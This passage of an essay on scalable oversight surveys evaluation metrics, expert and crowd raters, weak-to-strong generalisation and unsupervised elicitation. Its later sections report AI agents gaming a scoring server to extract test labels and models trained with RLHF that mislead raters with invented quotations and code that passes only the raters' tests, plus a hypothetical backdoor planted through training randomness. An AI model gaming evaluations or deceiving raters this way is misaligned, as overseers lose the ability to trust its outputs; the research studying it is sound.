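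Collecting several references reduces the influence of any one writer. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) notes that a major translation test in 2022 had only one English reference for each Chinese sentence, and proposes using language models to produce more. *References Matter* found that, on news articles, ROUGE scored against the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Model-written references are inexpensive but resemble one another more than human-written ones do. More references help only if one of them contains what the better output adds. For example, if ten trainees all overlook the renewal clause when writing their references, a summary that mentions it gets no credit for doing so.

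For win rates, researchers can replace the human baseline with a strong model. Suppose two models lead the human reference by three and four points. Their expected win rates against it are 95% and 98%, which are hard to tell apart. Against a baseline halfway between them, the rates are 38% and 62%. As with GDPval-AA, however, the scores no longer compare the models with people. A baseline from a similar model can also contain the same mistakes as the outputs being evaluated. If both summaries misstate the liability clause in the same way, the comparison will not reveal the error.

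Reference-free metrics dispense with the human text and score an output from the source alone. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object that such a metric is really another text generator. Any function M(x, y) that scores an output y for a source x has a highest-scoring output

y* = argmax M(x, y),

so the system that always writes y* is perfect by definition, however good or bad y* is. Prism-src, for example, scores a translation by how probable a particular translation model considers it. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which a man "has only one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human version, where higher is better.

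To test the argument more widely, Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs that scored highly on three reference-free metrics and then used those outputs as references. Scoring each system's texts by their similarity to these references gave almost the same results as the metrics themselves, with average correlations of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. A system that writes better than the metric's own model therefore loses marks for differing from it, which is the problem that dropping the human reference was meant to solve.

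Their evidence on quality is weaker because they judged the high-scoring outputs with reference-based metrics instead of human raters. They also acknowledge that earlier work found no sign that this bias distorted Prism-src's rankings. In Freitag and colleagues' 2023 contest, Prism-src came last, below a metric that assigned random scores, but four of the seven best metrics used no reference. One of them, GEMBA-MQM, reached a correlation of 0.99 with the translators on the Chinese systems, compared with COMET's 0.90. Reference-free scoring can work very well when the reference is poor, provided that the underlying model is good enough to identify the better translation. We know this only because professional translators had first found the errors in the contest's translations.

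## Can people judge work they could not have produced?

The translators who marked errors in the 2023 contest could have translated the same articles themselves. Raters lose that advantage once a model's work is better than anything they could write. The lawyer who needed someone to give her the two clause numbers lacked it too. Most proposals for scalable oversight assume that people can still judge work they could not have produced, because checking is easier than producing.

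### The argument that checking is easier

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in a wide range of fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. His examples run from mathematics to shopping. He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it, and that plan depends on this claim.

The mathematical example is NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables, each either true or false, and the problem is whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Trying every combination means testing 2^100, or about 10^30, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer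 scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly by any method.

Judging is also easier than doing in everyday cases. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare two phones without knowing how to build one, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike's academic example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of decisions.

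The argument also depends on alignment research resembling these fields. Leike admits that his examples only suggest that it does, but he also argues that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and research done entirely by people would struggle too.

Finally, if evaluating work is easier than producing it, people with AI help should have an edge over a system roughly as capable as they are. They can then supervise harder work, and use the resulting systems to help supervise harder work still. Leike does not expect this to continue forever, but it only has to last until AI systems can do useful alignment research.

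He also gives counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many supplements on sale are poor. Two of his caveats matter more for AI. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the code. He also leaves open how much easier it is to check code than to write it if running the code would be too dangerous.

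The analogy to NP gives less support than it seems to for the idea that people can judge work they could not have produced. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, some of these problems are hard to solve, but that would not show how many real tasks are easy to check.

Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short proof. A single combination of values that works proves that a formula can be made true, but nobody knows a method of proof that is always short for showing that no combination works. The supply contract has a similar asymmetry. If the summary gets the liability clause wrong, the lawyer can confirm the mistake in ten minutes once she is given two clause numbers. But when she approves the summary, she is asserting that it contains no serious mistake, which is a claim about all sixty pages.

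### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the premise in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). The title refers to Paul Christiano, whose proposals rely heavily on delegating work to AI. Wentworth expects that if he researched an object in his house in depth, such as his refrigerator or desk chair, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He thinks alignment research that people outsource to AI will go wrong in the same way.

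In the discussion under the essay, he adds cases where the buyer can't even state the test. Someone choosing a refrigerator wants the one that best serves their long-term values, but nobody can state those values precisely enough to check a refrigerator against them. A biology paper does not contain enough information to show whether its result is right. Specifying exactly what a contractor's large program should do can take as much work as writing it.

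*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses software to argue the opposite. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether it works properly takes little time. Both descriptions of software are accurate, because a few minutes of clicking will show whether photos load but reveal almost nothing about whether an attacker could steal the passwords.

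The household examples don't refute Leike's comparison. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults still could not have built a better one, so checking was easier than producing, but the buyer still got a bad refrigerator. Wentworth partly recognises this, since he thinks Christiano's real belief is stronger than the slogan, namely that checking is easy, not merely easier than producing. The stronger claim matters for supervision because a rater has to catch the errors that would do harm, even if writing the answer would have been harder.

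Wentworth's evidence is thin, however. He describes what he would expect to find if he investigated his possessions, but does not report having counted anything. He calls his view very testable but costly to test. One reader replied that a good reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code will ask for a simpler version, so the dangerous cases are those where the reviewer feels sure and is wrong. The lawyer comparing two accounts of foreign law might have asked for help if both had confused her, but she chose one because it read clearly.

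Leike is right about tasks where someone can state the test in advance and apply it to the finished work, such as a spreadsheet that has to add up, a program that has to pass a set of tests or, in the purest case, a formal proof. He is also right about any specific error someone has already pointed out. Wentworth is right about work whose value depends on facts outside the document or on the absence of kinds of faults the rater hasn't thought of. Many professional documents involve both kinds of judgment. A manager can check the price in a contract summary against the contract in seconds, but has to read the contract to find out whether the summary left out something important.

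Leike has since become more hopeful about alignment in general while conceding part of this. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), written at Anthropic, he notes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and he expects many current methods to work less well once people can't. He and his colleagues spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear test of success, and made little progress. They do not really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for do not benefit from reasoning.

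### What experts notice

Research on expertise helps explain why a person who can't do a task may also miss the flaws in someone else's attempt. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished one semester of the subject. They asked each person to sort the problems by how similar the solutions would be, without solving them on paper.

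Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates sorted by what they could see in each problem, and put "blocks on inclined planes" together. The doctoral students sorted by the law of physics that would solve each problem, such as the conservation of energy, and grouped problems that had no objects or wording in common. They also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

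Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. Two of these mentioned energy but had to be solved using conservation of momentum. A novice labelled both "Conservation of Energy". A physics graduate student sorted by law but differed from the researchers' classification on four problems, and a professor who had spent considerable time thinking about the solutions differed on one.

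A rater who reads like the novice will reward a legal summary for citing clauses and using the right terms, because those are the features he can see. But *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) reports that attempts to replicate the physics result often fail, because the difference between experts and novices depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) also found that experts relied mainly on the underlying law but did clearly worse when the problems' surface features were similar.

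In 1987 the psychologist John Hayes and colleagues proposed a model of revision that separates detecting a problem in a text from diagnosing it. A reader may sense that something is wrong with a paragraph but be unable to say what. Experienced writers were better than students at both detection and diagnosis. A rater who only has to choose between two answers can do so without a diagnosis, but then nobody can check whether the rater was reacting to a real error or to an unfamiliar style.

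Experts also often judge by intuition, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when anyone should trust it. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident judges and Klein the successes of people such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person needs long practice with good feedback to learn them. Confidence is not a substitute for either. Chess meets both conditions, unlike long-range political forecasting. Rating model outputs often fails the second. For example, the lawyer who approved the wrong account of the liability clause won't learn of the mistake unless the company is sued, perhaps years later.

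### Choosing between two experts

People without expertise regularly have to decide which specialist to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts contradict each other on a question that she can't assess herself. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
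- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who can assess the experts think of them, including through qualifications
- signs of interests or biases that could distort their views
- their past record

A novice can't follow the technical steps of an argument, but she can notice that one expert answered every objection and the other ignored several. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence, but someone can reply quickly and fluently without being right. A language model can reply fluently to nearly any objection, so this is probably weaker evidence with models than with people.

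Counting how many people agree helps only if their judgments are at least partly independent. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their teacher says, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. The same applies to a hundred answers from one model, and to a lesser degree to answers from different models with similar training data.

Goldman was most hopeful about track records, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become checkable by anyone later. A layperson who can't follow the calculation behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens on time. For a model's summaries, the company could have a specialist in the foreign law check twenty old cases and use the result to decide how far to trust the next hundred. This still requires someone competent to judge the first twenty, and it works only while the new cases resemble them.

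### Translations, judged by crowds and by professionals

Some of the best direct evidence on how expert and non-expert raters judge machine output comes from translation. In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft) reported that the group's system had reached human parity, defined as no significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw sentences one at a time in random order.

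Two groups re-examined the claim using the translations Microsoft released. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank the human translation, Microsoft's and one by Google. The raters went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Toral and colleagues then converted the rankings to scores. The human translation scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's among the professionals and 0.38 points higher among the researchers. Only the difference among the professionals was statistically significant.

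They also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is how often two raters agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The professionals reached 0.254 and the researchers 0.130, so the professionals were more consistent but still far from unanimous. With two people in one group and three in the other, individual habits could account for part of the difference.

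Expertise alone was not enough. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used only professional translators, who averaged 13.7 years of experience, and varied how much text they saw. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives the percentage of judgments that favored each version for conveying the meaning of the Chinese.

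| What the professionals saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference was not statistically significant on single sentences, which matches Microsoft's result, but the preference for the human translation was significant on whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A reader who sees only one of these names is much less likely to notice a mistake.

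The choice of source texts also helped the machine. Half of Microsoft's Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. When Toral and colleagues looked at those sentences separately, the machine scored slightly higher than the human translator, but the difference was not significant.

The largest of these comparisons came three years later. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of human and machine translations from a 2020 contest. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same texts on the same 0-to-6 scale. A separate group of professionals marked the errors they found, up to five per segment, using the error points that the 2023 contest later adopted. These are some of the results for the 2,000 segments translated from Chinese to English, with each translation's rank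 out of ten in brackets.

| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans, the professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP, the crowd's favourite | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

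The crowd ranks exaggerate the disagreement. The crowd's first and seventh places are only 0.08 points apart, so the crowd workers showed little preference for the machines. They couldn't tell most of the translations apart, though they did recognise the worst one. In the contest's official ratings, other crowd workers compared each translation with a reference and rated Human B the lowest of nine.

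For English-to-German translation, the crowd workers also ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second. A third human version was an existing translation that people had deliberately reworded as much as possible. The crowd workers ranked it fifth, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. The 2020 paper on parity cites an earlier study in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did in all 11 languages tested.

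These studies use the professionals' verdicts as the standard, so they cannot show how often the professionals were wrong. The professionals are more believable than the crowd mainly because they had to mark the words that were wrong, and because a separate group of professionals who gave only a score produced nearly the same ranking. In the 2023 contest, professionals rated most of the systems above the Chinese-to-English human reference, so they weren't simply favoring human work.

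### Replies to people in distress

It seems that any adult can judge how well someone comforts another person. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more.

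The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Crowd workers agreed with the experts less. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the same questions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67), but for crowd workers this relationship was weak (0.17). Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because most people write only moderately comforting messages when asked to, and may not recognise a very good one.

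Gemini's 0.60 against the experts' 0.58 doesn't show that it judged better than an expert, because the researchers compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' answers, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another individually. The crowd benefited from the same smoothing and still did worse. People wrote all the replies, so the experiment shows who can judge comforting messages but not who would spot the faults in a model's.

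### What a missed error costs

Suppose a company checks 1,000 model outputs, 10% of which contain a serious error. In this made-up example, a novice catches 40% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound outputs, while an expert catches 85% and wrongly rejects 5%.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved | 810 | 855 |
| Sound but rejected | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 85 |
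| Wrong but approved | 60 | 15 |
| Errors among approved outputs | 6.9% | 1.7% |

In general, if a share d of outputs contains a serious error, and a rater catches a share h of the errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the sound outputs, the share of errors among approved outputs is

d(1 − h) / [d(1 − h) + (1 − d)(1 − f)].

With these rates, the novice and the expert each approve 870 outputs. A manager who watched only the approval rate would see no difference between them, even though the novice lets through four times as many errors.

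Several novices can do better than the expert if their mistakes are independent and an output needs approval from every one of them. This takes five novices, and errors then make up 1.4% of what they approve, but they also reject 369 of the 900 sound outputs. If all the novices instead miss the same 60 errors, because spotting them takes specialist knowledge, adding novices makes the result worse. All 60 errors are still approved, while each added novice wrongly rejects more of the sound outputs. With five novices, errors make up 10% of what they approve, and training a model on these approvals would not teach it to avoid the errors they all miss.

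The expert's 85% catch rate depends on how she sees the outputs and which errors they contain. Professional translators did not reliably prefer the human translation when they saw one sentence at a time, and when a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of those that remain are hard to spot. If the expert's catch rate fell to 40%, 6.6% of the outputs she approved would be wrong, nearly the same share as for the novice.

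### How far experts agree

The professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study were trained in the same marking scheme and received similar shares of each system's work, but the strictest rater of Chinese-to-English translations gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. Freitag and colleagues calculated that averaging about 3,720 ratings per system gives a reliable ranking for this language pair, but that doesn't make any single rating reliable. In the experiment with whole articles, agreement between pairs of professional translators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32.

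The conference reviewers Leike cited also disagree a good deal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same NeurIPS experiments and reports that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. If each committee rejects half of what the other accepts, they disagree on as many papers as each accepts, so 23% disagreement implies that each accepted about 23%. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree 65% of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). Agreement of 77% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.35.

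Leike thought the committees' 77% agreement was impressive because people who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 70% to 80% of the time. But if those raters were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than the committees'. His case is stronger for the best papers, since by his account the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers that had been chosen for talks at the conference.

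Kirgis and colleagues wanted more reliable judgments of research done by AI, so they turned to people who had spent months working on the same questions. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit, and graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

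The agents had done all the engineering without help. The reviewers were impressed by their surveys of earlier research but found faults in their reasoning. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data from the model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms but buried them among minor ones.

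The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would have been. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the agents' own final reviews also rated the papers below acceptance. But because the reviewers had already worked on these questions themselves and both papers had large flaws, the experiment can't show whether they would catch a subtle mistake in a paper better than their own.

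## What does a model learn from ratings that contain errors?

Professional translators, industry experts and conference reviewers all make mistakes when they judge work, yet developers have to train models on ratings from people like them. A strong model can sometimes learn the standard the raters meant to apply and become more accurate than they are. It can also learn which faults the raters overlook and produce more of those faults. The outcome depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

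### Random slips and shared blind spots

Tired raters sometimes give the opposite of the answer they would give with care, regardless of what the summaries contain. These slips pull preferences, like win rates, towards 50%, but they don't change the order of the summaries. If slips affect a share f = 0.2 of comparisons, preferences of 60% and 90% shrink to 56% and 74%. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will therefore still rank the summaries correctly. For summaries of similar quality, it needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² = 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would without slips.

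Collecting more ratings does not correct an error that raters share. If lawyers who don't know the foreign law reliably prefer the reassuring account of the liability clause, each new comparison increases the probability the reward model assigns to that account being better.

Selection then makes the flaw more common. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain a flaw that raters miss and that makes a summary look better than any sound one. If a developer generates n summaries and keeps the one raters like best, the chance that it is flawed is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this case with two milder ones.

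| Summaries to choose from | Flaw makes a summary look best | Flaw has no effect on its appeal | Raters spot the flaw and rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 56% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 64 | 96% | 5% | practically 0% |

Raters overlook the flaw in both of the middle columns. It spreads only when it also makes the summary more attractive.

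Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With the penalty strength from the earlier example (β = 0.1), training to the exact maximum raises the share of flawed summaries from 5% to 28% if the reward model scores them 0.2 points higher than sound ones, and to 89% if it scores them 0.5 points higher.

### Students that outperform their supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is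 the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when its supervisor was about as able as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, the task most similar to rating model outputs. Students had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

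Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task the supervisor means. A supervisor's odd mistakes fit no concept the student already has, so they are hard to learn. Consistent with this, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

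The researchers also added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term did not help everywhere, and it sometimes hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

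Students did copy some errors. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake, and its PGR would be zero. On the reward modelling task, students much larger than their supervisor often improved at first and then got worse during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

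Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The large models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman work. Models also learn a lot about how people think, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

### Conditions for the gain

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student beats its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assumed that the student has more capacity than the teacher, that its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors.

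Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact result for a simple kind of student, a linear model trained to minimise squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. If A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels, then

supervisor's error = represented part + unrepresented part,

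student's error = A + represented part.

The student therefore improves on its supervisor only if the unrepresented part is larger than A. The supervisor's accuracy does not determine whether it is, because the same total error can be split in different ways.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student is better than its supervisor either, as one of their examples demonstrates. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, which count as +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the correct label is u/2 + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. If the correct label is −u/2 − v, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student are identical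 in both cases, so a developer who had only these could not tell the cases apart, however many inputs there were. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can provide the missing information.

Experiments confirm that a student's gain over its supervisor can disappear. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor learned from one kind of data and then labelled another, and the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted images. A theoretical analysis, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), finds that the gain can disappear even with unlimited data if a misleading correlation is stronger or weaker in the supervisor's training data than in the student's. *Trust Functions* (2026) draws on earlier theory to argue that students inherit a supervisor's systematic mistakes unless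 the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

PGR is hard to use when raters can no longer judge the outputs, which is the situation that motivates it. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to measure how often the supervisor and student are right and to train a ceiling model. Nobody has those labels in that situation, so researchers can only measure PGR on tasks with known answers and hope that a method that works there will also work when the answers are unknown.

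### Automated researchers

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from a different research direction. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

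One of their better methods estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own predictions under several differently worded prompts. It then replaced the weak labels with these corrected estimates, trained the student on them, and used the student to improve the estimates again. It reached a PGR of 0.78. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's predictions poorly, having tried only a forced choice between two answers.

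The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct test labels and returned a PGR score. An agent could work out a correct label by changing its answer to one question and watching the score. On a coding task, agents bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong student by running the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had expected none of these tricks, and they recommend testing any method that agents discover on entirely new datasets. The agents' best method passed such a test on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding.

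The 0.97 is therefore evidence that agents can search quickly for training methods when a server can score each attempt. To score attempts at the liability clause, the server would need data on how the foreign courts interpret it. Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 also relied on existing measures, with Claude training models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and sycophancy.

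### Using the model's own labels

If a strong model already understands the task, a developer might do without the raters' labels. Methods that try this are called unsupervised elicitation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a search procedure looks for a set of labels that fit together. The model should be able to predict each label from all the others, and the labels should not contradict one another. The score of a set is

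U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the weight of the first term. The search begins with a handful of random labels, typically eight. At each step it labels or relabels one example, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, though less often as the search goes on, so that it does not get stuck early.

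A set of claims might include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests", together with their reverses. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can predict the labels most easily when both original claims are labeled true, so that labeling gets the highest score.

Wen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama models on labels found in this way and compared them with models trained on labels from outside.

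| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One human judgment per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

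Human annotators got only about 60% on the last task, so the model's labels led to better results than theirs could have. The researchers also trained two chat assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on the model's own labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores came from a reward model based on Claude Opus 4, so they are evidence of equal quality only to the extent that they are accurate.

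The method's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Random errors may do more harm here than in training because this test put the labelled examples in the model's prompt, which has room for far fewer examples than a training set. Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels also fit the model's understanding of the task more closely.

This dependence on the model's understanding is also the method's main weakness. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. A company that wants an unusual house style would have the same problem.

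A worse failure can occur when the model finds a coherent but wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. They picked one of the two at random and added a statement that some character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation, which is less noticeable, usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

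Canavan and colleagues tested prompting methods and simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, but did not test fine-tuning. They also used a similar search procedure that needs less compute, so their results may not fully apply to the original procedure. In these experiments, someone with the correct labels could see that the methods had failed. But a developer would use such methods because there were no correct labels, and might not notice a failure until it caused serious harm.

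### Outputs that fool the rater

The opposite outcome is that training makes a model better at getting raters' approval but no better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The raters were 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

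The researchers then trained both models with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the problem's two easiest tests, to imitate the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. For each task, raters judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

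| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by raters | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

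After the model was trained with the specific reward model, the raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. The raters had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and supported by invented quotations or statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on simple tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

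As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved increased much less than with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the models misleading.

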